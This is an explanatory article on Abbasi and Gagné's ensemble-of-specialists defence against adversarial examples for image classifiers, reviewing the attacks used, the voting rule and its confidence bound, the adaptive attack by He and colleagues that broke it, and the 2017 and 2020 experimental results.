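# Christian Gagné and Mahdieh Abbasi's ensembles of specialist networks as a defence against adversarial examples

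## Adversarial examples and the option of refusing to answer

The specialists ensemble is a method of protecting image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories, against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. For example, an altered photograph of a cat may look unchanged to a person, but the network classifies it as a frog. The method replaces a single network with a group of networks, most of which learn only some of the categories. If the networks disagree about an image, the group rejects it instead of classifying it. Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné proposed the method in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), a short workshop paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning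 conferences.

Gagné has been a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Université Laval in Quebec City since 2008. He also directs its Institute Intelligence and Data. On his page, *Christian Gagné*, he lists the robustness and generalization of deep neural networks among his interests, along with applications in microscopy, health, transport and energy. Abbasi was his doctoral student from 2015 to 2020, going by the dates in *Mahdieh Abbasi's Bio*, and Denis Laurendeau co-supervised her.

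Gagné and Abbasi returned to the idea in 2020 with Arezoo Rajabi and Rakesh Bobba of Oregon State University. Their paper, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020), added a mathematical bound on the ensemble's confidence and tested the defence against attackers who know about it. It won the best paper award at the 33rd Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence (Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, *Welcome to Canadian AI 2020!*, 2020). The second chapter of Abbasi's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the fullest account. Much of the rest of the thesis explores another way of refusing, using a single network with an extra output for inputs that belong to none of its classes.

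### What a classifier outputs

A classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values and computes one score for each class. Its last step, a function called softmax, turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become probabilities of about 98%, 2% and less than 1%. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until the right class gets a high probability on a large set of labelled images. The probabilities add up to 1 for any input, and an ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these".

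Abbasi and Gagné worked with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for images, and two standard collections of very small pictures. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour and 32 pixels square, each showing an object from one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. CIFAR-10 is much harder. The network they used to build their attacks in 2017 classified 9,943 of the MNIST test images correctly, but only 8,152 of the CIFAR-10 ones.

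### Adversarial examples and why they transfer

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for class l, which is low when the network gives that class a high probability. This approximation produced an adversarial example for every image they tried. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, so the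 damage depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including networks with different architectures or starting weights and networks trained on entirely separate images. This effect is called transfer, and its rate varied widely. In one test, they used two small networks, with 100 and 200 units in each hidden layer, that both classified their training images perfectly. Adversarial versions of those images made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, while those made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Images made on a simple linear classifier, with changes more than twice as large, fooled both networks in nearly half of cases. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 fooled neither network.

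Why adversarial examples transfer between models is still not settled. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) mentions two of the proposed explanations. One is that networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny pixel changes add up. The other is that different networks learn the same "non-robust features", faint patterns that predict the class well but that people do not notice. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of all possible images where a model's answer switches from one class to another. They found the boundaries close together in every kind of direction. They also estimated that adversarial examples fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions such regions have, the more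 likely the regions of two models are to overlap.

Tramèr and colleagues constructed cases in which adversarial examples made for one model do not fool another. These cases gave them hope that a defence might stop transferred attacks even if a direct attack on the model still works. Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble rests on a similar hope, because networks that learn different sets of classes should have decision boundaries in different places.

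Distrusting low-confidence answers does little to protect an ordinary network against adversarial examples, because the network gives its wrong answers to them with high confidence too. Abbasi attributes this to poor calibration, meaning that modern CNNs tend to be confident whether they are right or wrong. In an example from her thesis, a three-layer CNN trained on MNIST confidently classifies pictures of letters, and even photographs of natural scenes, as digits.

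The softmax formula partly explains this. Confidence depends only on how far the top score leads the others, not on whether the image resembles anything in the training set. An attacker can also keep altering the image until the wrong class is well ahead. If the cat and frog scores in the example above were swapped, the network would answer "frog" with 98% confidence.

### The attacks and the attackers

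Szegedy and colleagues' search is slow. Later attacks are faster or give the attacker more control, and the experiments on the specialists ensemble repeatedly use five of them. In the formulas, L(x, y) is the network's loss on image x for class y.

- Fast gradient sign (FGS) works out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss for the true class y, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L(x, y)/∂x).
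- Targeted fast gradient sign (T-FGS) starts from a wrong class y′ of the attacker's choice and moves every pixel so as to lower the loss for that class: x′ = x − ε · sign(∂L(x, y′)/∂x).
- Iterative fast gradient sign (I-FGS) repeats the FGS move with a smaller step, working out the direction afresh each time, and usually gets by with a smaller total change.
- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat, moves the image straight towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the answer changes.
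- CW, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for a small change that leads to a chosen wrong class, and has a setting, κ, for the margin by which that class must win. A large κ makes the change more visible, but the resulting images fool the network with high confidence and transfer better.

The 2017 paper used FGS, DeepFool and the original search by Szegedy and colleagues. CW, T-FGS and I-FGS came in with the 2020 paper.

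All of these attacks need the gradients of some network, so much depends on what the attacker can access. In a black-box attack, as Abbasi and her co-authors use the term, the attacker knows nothing of the defence. He makes adversarial examples on his own network and relies on them transferring to the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such an attack can succeed without any details of the target's architecture, weights or training data. The thesis describes a more laborious variant, in which the attacker sends images to the target and trains a stand-in network to imitate its answers. Abbasi and Gagné's own black-box attacker was fairly well equipped, because in 2017 his network had the same architecture as the members of the ensemble and differed from an ordinary CNN of theirs only in its random starting weights.

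A grey-box attacker knows the design of the defence but not its weights, and can therefore train another specialists ensemble and practise attacks on it. A white-box attacker also knows the weights, and can compute gradients through the defence itself.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test, whereas a white-box attack is one in which the attacker has full access to the model. Abbasi treats the two terms as equivalent in an appendix to the thesis, but someone who runs plain FGS on the ensemble's gradients has full access without having adapted the attack to the way the ensemble votes. The distinction matters here because He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defense*, broke the specialists ensemble with an adaptive attack in the same year the ensemble appeared.

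### Classifying correctly or refusing

Defences in 2017 took one of two approaches. The better known, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples, gives them their correct labels, and trains the network on them together with clean images so that it learns to classify both. The other approach detects adversarial examples and rejects them, leaving the decision to a person or another system.

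Abbasi and Gagné wanted a system that would reject suspicious images rather than try to classify them "properly at any cost", for two reasons. First, a network trained on certain kinds of adversarial example resists those kinds but may well be fooled by others. Training on a more varied collection helps, but an attacker can always devise a kind that the collection lacks. Second, they cited two papers from 2015 and 2016 as evidence that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images.

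The coverage argument has held up better than the one about accuracy. In her thesis, Abbasi could cite a later finding by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh that networks trained to withstand changes that are small in every pixel remained vulnerable to changes that are small only in total. The evidence on accuracy was already mixed when the 2017 paper came out. Szegedy and colleagues had trained a small MNIST network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples, and its error on clean test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with ordinary regularization. But that result came from one small network on an easy task, so it is weak evidence about CIFAR-10.

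Detection does not escape the coverage problem by itself. Many detectors are themselves networks trained to tell adversarial from clean images, and as Abbasi and colleagues observe, they too depend on having seen the right kinds. The specialists ensemble avoids this because no member of it trains on adversarial examples at all. (They do play a part in deciding which classes go to which specialist.)

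In the thesis, a correct answer has a risk of 0, a wrong answer a risk of 1, and a refusal a risk of δ, where 0 ≤ δ < 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering carries an expected risk of 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1 − δ. For example, if a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should refuse whenever its chance of being right is under 80%.

The right value of δ depends on who handles the refused image. In a hospital, a doctor can look at it. A self-driving car, which Abbasi also has in mind, leaves much less time for a second opinion. Estimating p is also difficult, because an ordinary network's only estimate of it is its confidence, which adversarial examples distort. By 2020 Abbasi had accepted Carlini and Wagner's finding that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

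Abbasi and Gagné took the idea of refusing to answer from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that must handle inputs from outside the classes they learned. They drew most directly on a 2016 paper by Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. The paper replaces the softmax step with OpenMax, which has an additional output for "unknown". OpenMax stores the average activations of the network's second-to-last layer for each class, measures how far a new image's activations lie from those averages, and converts the distances into a probability that the image is an outlier. This helped against synthetic images that look like nothing to a person but that a network labels with confidence. Bendale and Boult reported that it failed on harder cases, where the true class and the wrong class lie close together. FGS and DeepFool produce such cases.

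An adversarial example may not be "unknown" in this sense, because a cat with a few altered pixels is still a cat, and cat is one of the classes. Abbasi answers that adversarial examples look like clean images but differ from them statistically, and cites work suggesting that they lie near the region that natural images occupy but not in it. If so, a detector could use this difference to identify them, though OpenMax's failure on FGS and DeepFool suggests that distance from a class average is too coarse a measure for this.

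Abbasi and Gagné kept Bendale and Boult's rule for refusing to answer. If the classifier's confidence is above a threshold τ, it gives the most probable class as the answer; otherwise it rejects the image by assigning it to an extra class, number K + 1 in a problem with K classes. With an ordinary CNN, no value of τ works well, because a threshold high enough to catch most adversarial examples also rejects many clean images. They needed a classifier whose confidence would fall on adversarial examples and stay high on everything else, and they tried to get one from disagreement among networks that had learned different classes.

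## How the specialists are chosen and how they vote

The idea of combining one generalist with many specialists comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their main network, trained on an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels, had taken about six months to train, so an ordinary ensemble would have taken years. Instead they trained 61 specialists, each starting from the main network's weights and concentrating on 300 classes that the main network tended to predict together, such as different kinds of bridge. Each specialist took a few days to train, and together they raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%.

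Abbasi and Gagné credit this paper for the way they form their subsets, but they use specialists for a different purpose and nearly reverse the design. Hinton and colleagues grouped easily confused classes so that a specialist could learn to tell them apart, whereas Abbasi and Gagné separate each class from those it is easily confused with, so that an attack will split the vote. Hinton's specialists also have a "dustbin" class for everything outside their 300 classes. Abbasi and Gagné's specialists have no dustbin and never see classes outside their subset in training, so they mislabel any image from those classes.

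### From the fooling matrix to 21 networks

The subsets come from the fooling matrix. Abbasi and Gagné make FGS adversarial examples from training images and record the wrong answers in this matrix, with one row for each true class and one column for each answer. They chose FGS because it takes little compute and its examples transfer well, often leading different networks to the same wrong class.

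The errors are far from evenly spread. In the CIFAR-10 matrix that Abbasi prints in her thesis, 65% of altered automobiles become trucks and 52% of altered deer become frogs. "Frog" is the commonest wrong answer for six of the nine other classes, while "dog" accounts for only about 1% of errors. The pattern does not simply follow visual resemblance, since altered cats become frogs 43% of the time and dogs only 7% of the time. (The caption gives 500 examples per class, but every entry is a multiple of 0.02%, which points to 5,000.)

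Each row then splits the classes into two subsets, one for each of two specialists. Under the 2017 rule, the first subset includes the wrong answers from most to least frequent until they cover at least 80% of the errors. For airplanes, bird (22.00%), truck (19.24%), frog (18.46%) and ship (17.70%) cover only 77.40%, so the first subset also includes deer (15.20%). One specialist learns these five classes, and the other learns the remaining five (airplane, automobile, cat, dog and horse).

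The 2020 rule takes every wrong answer whose entry is above the row's average. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues has a sum where the text describes an average, but no entry could exceed the sum. With ten classes the average is 10%, so the airplane row splits as before, because the next entry, cat, is 3.88%.

The two rules sometimes select different classes. In the automobile row, only truck is above average, so the 2020 rule produces a specialist with a single class. Softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1, so this network would classify every image as a truck. The 80% rule avoids this by adding ship and frog.

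For a problem with K classes, the K rows give 2K specialists. Adding the generalist makes 2K + 1 networks, or 21 for ten classes. The table applies the 80% rule to the matrix in the thesis, but the thesis uses the later rule, so these subsets illustrate the design and may differ from the ones Abbasi and Gagné used in 2017.

| Row | Specialist in the common errors | Specialist in the rest |
|---|---|---|
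| Airplane | bird, truck, frog, ship, deer | airplane, automobile, cat, dog, horse |
| Automobile | truck, ship, frog | airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, horse |
| Bird | frog, deer, cat, truck | airplane, automobile, bird, dog, horse, ship |
| Cat | frog, deer, bird, truck | airplane, automobile, cat, dog, horse, ship |
| Deer | frog, bird, horse | airplane, automobile, cat, deer, dog, ship, truck |
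| Dog | frog, bird, deer, cat | airplane, automobile, dog, horse, ship, truck |
| Frog | deer, bird, cat | airplane, automobile, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
| Horse | frog, deer, bird | airplane, automobile, cat, dog, horse, ship, truck |
| Ship | truck, bird, frog, airplane | automobile, cat, deer, dog, horse, ship |
| Truck | frog, automobile, deer, bird | airplane, cat, dog, horse, ship, truck |

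A class never appears among its own common errors, so the two specialists from its row always separate it from them.

### The vote

Hinton and colleagues use the generalist's output to choose which specialists to run. An adversarial example that fools the generalist would also cause the wrong specialists to be chosen, so Abbasi and Gagné run all the networks on every image and count votes.

Every class appears in exactly one of the two subsets from each row, so K specialists and the generalist are trained on it. That is K + 1 networks, or 11 when there are ten classes. Each network votes for its most probable class. If all 11 networks trained on a class vote for it, that class wins, and the ensemble's output is the average of their probabilities. If no class wins, the output is the average over all 21 networks, where each specialist gives a probability of zero to any class it was not trained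 on. Two classes can never both win, as He and colleagues point out, because the generalist has only one vote.

Suppose the ensemble is given a clean picture of a cat. The 11 networks trained on cats all classify it as "cat" with nearly 100% confidence, and so does the ensemble. The other ten can only assign it to other classes, but the algorithm ignores them. Now suppose one of the 11 classifies the picture as "dog" and gives "cat" only 5%. No class wins, so the algorithm averages all 21 networks, including the ten that give "cat" a probability of zero. Even if the other ten networks trained on cats give "cat" 100%, the ensemble's confidence in "cat" falls from nearly 100% to (10 + 0.05)/21, or about 48%.

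### Why a threshold of one half is enough

Abbasi and colleagues prove a general limit on confidence when no class wins. In an ensemble of M members, the leading class then has fewer than M/2 + 1/2 votes, and each member voting for it gives it a probability of at most 1. They assume that the other members give it a probability of almost 0, because CNNs assign very high confidence to whatever class they predict. Dividing the total by M gives a confidence below 0.5 + 1/(2M), which is about 0.524 for 21 members. On this basis they fix the threshold at 0.5 for every data set and attack, whereas other methods have to tune it.

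No disagreement can fall between 0.5 and 0.524, because votes are whole numbers and the leading class in a disagreement can have at most 10 of the 21, which is 0.476.

The assumption about dissenting members turns out to be unnecessary as well, by a short argument that the papers do not give. Take any class that has not won, and let v be its number of votes, so that v is at most K. The v members that voted for it give it a probability of at most 1 each. The other K + 1 − v members trained on it preferred some other class, so they cannot have given it more than 1/2. The remaining K members were not trained on it and give it zero. With M = 2K + 1, its average probability is therefore at most

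[v + (K + 1 − v)/2] / M = (K + 1 + v) / (2M) ≤ (2K + 1) / (2M) = 1/2

The confidence could reach exactly 1/2 only if ten members each gave one class a probability of 1 and the eleventh split its probability evenly between two classes. The 2020 version rejects even that case, because it accepts only confidence above the threshold (the 2017 version also accepted confidence equal to it). So a threshold of 0.5 catches every disagreement, regardless of how well the networks are calibrated.

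A unanimous vote nearly always passes, since it fails only if 11 networks agree on a class but give it an average probability of 50% or less. The defence is therefore in effect a unanimity test, and the probabilities matter little at this threshold. With a higher threshold, the main difference is that the agreeing networks must also be confident.

Unanimity is hard to reach on clean images too. If each of the 11 networks trained on cats recognised a cat 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 would recognise it only 57% of the time. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so the real figure should be higher, but they are bound to fall short of unanimity on some clean images.

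If two rows split the classes in the same way, they produce duplicate subsets, and both papers suggest dropping the repeated specialists. Each class then belongs to only K members, but the 2017 algorithm still requires K + 1 votes, so no class could win and the ensemble would average all its members on every image. Abbasi and Gagné found no duplicates on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so this did not affect their results. The 2020 version requires M/2 votes, rounded up, which stays correct because the subsets come in complementary pairs and a repeated split always removes one whole pair. The limit of 1/2 also still holds, with the number of remaining pairs in place of K.

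### Whether an attack must cause disagreement

The defence also needs adversarial examples to make the members disagree in the first place, and Gagné and Abbasi's argument that they will has a gap.

Abbasi and colleagues consider a black-box attacker who alters a picture of a cat until his own ordinary network answers "frog". Frog is a common error for cats, so the cat row puts the two classes in different specialists. At least one member trained on cats was therefore never trained on frogs and cannot answer "frog", so the members trained on cats cannot all be fooled into the same answer. The researchers conclude that the ensemble will disagree and its confidence will fall. They add that these members are harder to fool together when the members share few wrong classes.

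Everything up to the conclusion is right, but "frog" needs the votes of the 11 members trained on frogs, not those of the members trained on cats. If "frog" wins, the algorithm ignores the vote of the specialist that learned cats but not frogs. Abbasi and colleagues give the correct condition in their next paragraph, on white-box attacks, where they say that the attacker must fool every specialist trained on the false class.

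In the table, only three of the 11 members that "frog" needs were also trained on cats: the generalist and the common-error specialists from the bird and dog rows. The other eight cannot answer "cat". An attacker who wants "automobile", which accounts for 0.30% of errors on cats, faces seven members that can recognise a cat and vote against the attack. Under the 2020 rule, the counts are four and seven. Separating cats from frogs has therefore removed many of the networks best placed to block the most common error.

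Cats are not typical of every class, though. "Deer" is the second most common error for cats, and there too seven of the 11 members were trained on cats. The pattern is reversed for birds, where eight members were trained on both birds and the most common error, "frog", but only four on both birds and the rarest, "automobile". Over all ten classes, an average of 5.4 members can recognise the true class when the attack leads to its most common error, and 7.2 when it leads to its rarest. The number is lower for the most common error in six classes and higher in the other four. The weakest case is a dog mistaken for a frog, where only two members were trained on both classes.

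Gagné and Abbasi's extra condition does not help. It holds for all ten classes in this table, since no wrong class is common to all the members trained on a given class. Yet the 11 members trained on frogs can still all agree on "frog".

The count disproves the guarantee, but it does not make a unanimous false vote likely. The eight members that were not trained on cats must still all answer "frog", when most of them could also answer "deer", "bird" or "truck". If each of the 11 members independently answered "frog" with a probability of 90%, they would be unanimous only 31% of the time. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, since all 11 were trained on the same pictures of frogs. Nine of the ten specialists among them also choose between only three to five classes, which leaves fewer ways to disagree. Warren He and colleagues later attacked the ensemble on MNIST and found that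 common confusions needed less distortion than other targets.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When an adversarial example fooled two different networks, both gave the same wrong answer in 13% to 40% of cases, a high rate given that 999 wrong answers were possible.

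The tendency is stronger with ten classes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues studied several architectures on CIFAR-10 and two other ten-class datasets in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). When an example transferred, the second network usually made the same mistake as the first. The more often examples transferred between two networks, the more often the mistakes matched (correlation above 0.99). Still, some mistakes differed even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights, and larger changes to the image did not make these differing mistakes rarer.

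Waseda and colleagues attribute the differences to non-robust features. An altered image of a cat may carry faint patterns of both "dog" and "frog", and a network's answer depends on which it relies on more. This gives some support to specialization, because a network that has never learned "dog" has little reason to use dog patterns in the same way as one that has. However, both studies compared networks trained on the same classes, so neither tested specialists.

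The tendency towards shared mistakes is also a problem for the design. Abbasi and Gagné rely on it when they use the fooling matrix to predict the mistakes that an attack made on another network will cause. But the more reliably an attack leads every network to the same wrong class, the more easily that class can win unanimously.

### Gradients that point in different directions

For a white-box attacker, Abbasi and colleagues offer a different argument. He has to use the gradient of the whole ensemble, which adds up the gradients of its members. For a picture of class k, and with the sum running over the K + 1 members trained on k, it is

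∂L/∂x = −(1/h̄ₖ) · 1/(K + 1) · Σᵢ ∂hₖⁱ/∂x

where hₖⁱ is the probability that member i gives to class k and h̄ₖ is the ensemble's average. These members have learned different sets of classes, so their gradients probably lead towards different wrong answers. A step that mixes them should push the members apart and break the agreement that a confident error requires. The authors expect iterative attacks to have an even harder time, because once the members disagree the average takes in all 21 networks and the directions become more varied still.

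That last step does not follow from their own definitions. Specialists that were not trained on class k give it a fixed probability of zero, so they add nothing to the gradient. Averaging over 21 networks instead of 11 divides the same sum by a larger number, and the factor 1/h̄ₖ exactly cancels the difference. An attacker who only tries to lower the probability of the true class therefore has the same gradient before and after the vote breaks down.

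The more basic claim, that the gradients differ, is plausible, but differing gradients don't necessarily stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another, although all five had learned the same 1,000 classes. Adversarial examples still transferred between them. The networks' boundaries around the correct class lined up well, and Tramèr and colleagues later found much the same with their own measurements.

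Perpendicular gradients do not cancel. If 11 gradients of equal length are all at right angles, a step along their average moves about 30% as far in each gradient's direction as a step of the same length along that gradient alone. To have the same effect on every member, the attacker needs a step about 3.3 times as long, provided the networks behave almost linearly over that distance. The attack is therefore harder but still possible. To block it, the members' gradients would have to oppose one another, which training on different classes does not guarantee.

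Liu and colleagues found that single-step attacks on a group of networks did not always fool even the networks in that group, and they suspected that this was because the networks' gradients were perpendicular. A slower attack, which took 100 steps and added up the updates from four networks at each one, did much better. When they aimed it at a wrong class of their choice, each of the four networks gave that answer for between 63% and 99% of the images. Those networks were generalists without a voting rule, but the attack could lead them all to the same false answer even though their gradients pointed in different directions.

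## What the experiments showed and how the defence was broken

### The 2017 tests

Abbasi and Gagné first tested the ensemble against an attacker who did not know it existed. They trained a separate network, took every test image that it classified correctly, and altered each one with three attacks: FGS, DeepFool and the original search by Szegedy and colleagues. They then gave the altered images to a single network, a plain ensemble of five generalists and the ensemble of specialists. Each of these networks had three convolutional layers.

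On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the specialists ensemble had a confidence below 0.5 on most of the adversarial examples that it misclassified, whichever attack was used. The single network and the plain ensemble were much more confident in their mistakes. On clean MNIST images, all three systems had about the same confidence. On CIFAR-10, however, requiring a unanimous vote also gave the specialists ensemble low confidence in some clean images that it classified correctly, so a threshold of 0.5 rejected them too.

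The comparison flatters the specialists ensemble, because Abbasi and Gagné emphasised the error rates at a threshold of 0.5. That level suits this ensemble's vote, but it catches few of a single network's errors, which usually come with higher confidence. A fairer test would give each system its own best threshold, as the 2020 paper does. The results for Szegedy and colleagues' attack also owe something to the attack itself, whose examples transferred poorly. Many of them did not fool the other networks in the first place. (The 2017 formula for errors on clean images, as printed, counts a correctly classified image twice if the system rejects it. The 2020 paper corrects this.)

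Abbasi and Gagné presented the work as a poster on 24 April 2017, according to the workshop programme of ICLR (2017). Less than three months later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had broken the defence.

### An attack designed for the ensemble

Warren He, James Wei, Xinyun Chen, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They chose the specialists ensemble as one of three test cases. They posted a preprint in June 2017 and published a revised version at that year's USENIX Workshop on Offensive Technologies.

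Warren He and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the networks and knew how the ensemble voted. They drew 100 test images at random, discarded any that the ensemble misclassified, and picked a random wrong class as the target for each of the rest. The attack succeeded only if every network trained on the target class voted for it. They used only MNIST because the CIFAR-10 networks described in Abbasi and Gagné's 2017 paper were so inaccurate that the ensemble had low confidence even on clean images.

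The attack succeeded on every image, according to both versions of the paper. He and colleagues give the success rate as 99% in the slides for their workshop talk, which would mean about one failure. Either way, an attacker who knows the defence can nearly always produce the unanimous false vote it is meant to prevent.

What the defence can still do is force the attacker to alter the image more. He and colleagues measured the distortion as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixels running from 0 to 1. The two versions of their paper give very different estimates of the extra distortion:

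| | June preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack had to achieve | a unanimous vote | a unanimous vote with confidence above 0.9997 |
| Average distortion, specialists ensemble | 2.50 | 3.87 |
| Increase over a single network | 81.2% | 6.03% |
| Average distortion for common confusions | 1.86 | 3.06 |

The 81.2% in He and colleagues' preprint is probably too high. It implies that a single network needed a distortion of about 1.38, which is the figure the preprint gives for an undefended MNIST network in its tests of another defence. Those tests counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas the attack on the specialists had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. If the 81.2% was calculated from that figure, part of it comes from the harder task and not from the ensemble.

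The published version compares the ensemble with a single network under similar attacks. The attack on the single network also aimed at chosen classes, and it had to reach that network's average confidence on clean images, about 0.999. This took a distortion of 3.65, so the ensemble's 3.87 is only 6.03% more. But the required confidence was far above the defence's threshold of 0.5 for accepting an image. Neither version measures the extra distortion needed at the thresholds the two systems would use in practice.

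A distortion of 3.87, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, comes to about 0.14 per pixel, which would probably be visible on a plain black background. The preprint, where the distortion was 2.50, described the altered digits as imperceptibly distorted, while the published version calls the distortion small.

In 33 of the attacks, the randomly chosen class was one of the common errors for the true class. These attacks needed less distortion than average, even though the specialists' subsets are built around common errors. He and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is weaker against these attacks. That would fit the earlier count on CIFAR-10, where common errors often faced fewer members that had learned the true class. But digits that networks often confuse may be closer together, in which case a single network would show the same pattern. He and colleagues give no single-network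 figure for those 33 pairs, so the cause is uncertain.

The published version includes thanks to Abbasi for discussing the work, which the preprint lacks. It also corrects the preprint's description of the ensemble's confidence, from the fraction of networks that voted for the winning class to the average of their probabilities. The discussion may have prompted this correction and the stricter confidence requirement that came with it.

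Warren He and colleagues concluded that anyone testing a defence should use strong attacks, because FGS is fast but can fail where a slower search succeeds, and should assume that the attacker knows the defence. Abbasi and Gagné's 2017 tests had included a slow search, but no attack that took the ensemble into account.

### The 2020 tests on transferred attacks

Abbasi and colleagues returned to the ensemble in 2020 with more attacks, a larger network for CIFAR-10 and two measures of error. They call both measures risk rates:

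E_A = adversarial examples misclassified and accepted / all adversarial examples

E_D = (clean images misclassified and accepted + clean images classified correctly but rejected) / all clean images

The adversarial risk, E_A, is the share of attacks that get through. The clean risk, E_D, is the share of ordinary images that the system handles wrongly. If the system rejects an ordinary image that it would have misclassified, that does not count as an error.

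The main tests were again black-box attacks, using adversarial examples generated on a separate network. Abbasi and colleagues produced 2,000 examples each with FGS and T-FGS, changing every pixel by 0.2 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They made only 200 with CW, which is slow, and set its confidence margin κ to 40. The fourth attack was DeepFool. The specialists ensemble again used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the single network and the plain ensemble each used the threshold that minimised E_A + E_D.

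The table shows the results from Abbasi's thesis, with the adversarial risk first and the clean risk second, in percent.

| Images and attack | Single network | Plain ensemble | Specialists ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGS | 48.21 / 0.84 | 24.02 / 1.10 | 18.58 / 0.73 |
| MNIST, T-FGS | 28.15 / 0.84 | 18.35 / 1.10 | 18.05 / 0.73 |
| MNIST, CW | 41.50 / 0.84 | 28.50 / 1.10 | 24.00 / 0.73 |
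| MNIST, DeepFool | 88.68 / 0.84 | 72.73 / 1.10 | 54.24 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, FGS | 59.37 / 12.11 | 36.59 / 18.50 | 25.66 / 21.25 |
| CIFAR-10, T-FGS | 23.47 / 12.11 | 8.37 / 13.79 | 4.21 / 21.25 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 51.50 / 12.11 | 4.00 / 13.79 | 3.50 / 21.25 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 28.81 / 12.11 | 7.70 / 18.50 | 6.02 / 21.25 |

On MNIST, the specialists ensemble had the lowest risk of both kinds against every attack. Its lead over the plain ensemble ranged from 0.3 percentage points on T-FGS to 18 on DeepFool, but more than half of the DeepFool examples still got past it. Abbasi points out that people would also struggle to classify some of the accepted images, because the altered digits resemble the wrong class.

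On CIFAR-10, the specialists ensemble still lets the fewest attacks through, but it mishandles 21.25% of clean images. The plain ensemble does better on three of the four attacks by E_A + E_D, the combined measure that Abbasi and colleagues used to set the thresholds. For CW, the plain ensemble's total is 17.79, against 24.75 for the specialists ensemble. The specialists ensemble does better only on FGS, with 46.91 against 55.09.

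Adding the two rates treats adversarial and clean images as equally common. If a fraction a of the images are adversarial, the overall risk is a·E_A + (1 − a)·E_D. The specialists ensemble then beats the plain one on CIFAR-10 only if at least 20% of all images are FGS examples. The minimum is 62% for DeepFool, 64% for T-FGS and 94% for CW. Few systems face attacks that often, and resetting the plain ensemble's threshold for each mixture could only raise these shares.

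However, E_D is also harsh on a system designed to reject inputs, because it counts a rejection as a mistake, while Abbasi's own definition of risk gives rejections a smaller penalty. Most of the specialists' errors on clean images are probably rejections, because a wrong answer requires a unanimous vote for the wrong class. An error rate of 21.25% may be tolerable where a person can easily check the rejected images. The table does not separate rejections from wrong answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

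The plain ensemble had the disadvantage of being smaller, with 5 networks against the specialist ensemble's 21. Only 11 of the 21 learn any given class, so training them all takes about as many passes over the images as training 11 generalists. But the plain ensemble had the advantage of a threshold tuned to each attack, which a real defender could not set without knowing the attack in advance. The results don't show which of these differences matters more. Abbasi and colleagues did not test an ensemble of 21 generalists that also had to vote unanimously, which would have separated the effect of specialization from those of size and the voting rule.

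Abbasi suggests reducing the clean risk by allowing one or two of the relevant specialists to disagree. She expects this to let more adversarial examples through, and leaves the choice to the user.

### The white-box tests and gradient masking

Abbasi and colleagues also ran three attacks directly on each system, using its own gradients. An attack counted as successful if the system gave a wrong answer with confidence above its threshold, which was 0.5 for the specialists ensemble and 0.9 for the other two. The success rates, in percent, were:

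| Images and attack | Single network | Plain ensemble | Specialists ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGS | 89.94 | 71.58 | 45.15 |
| MNIST, T-FGS | 66.16 | 50.64 | 27.43 |
| MNIST, I-FGS | 66.84 | 48.62 | 13.63 |
| CIFAR-10, FGS | 86.16 | 42.65 | 34.10 |
| CIFAR-10, T-FGS | 81.38 | 13.96 | 7.43 |
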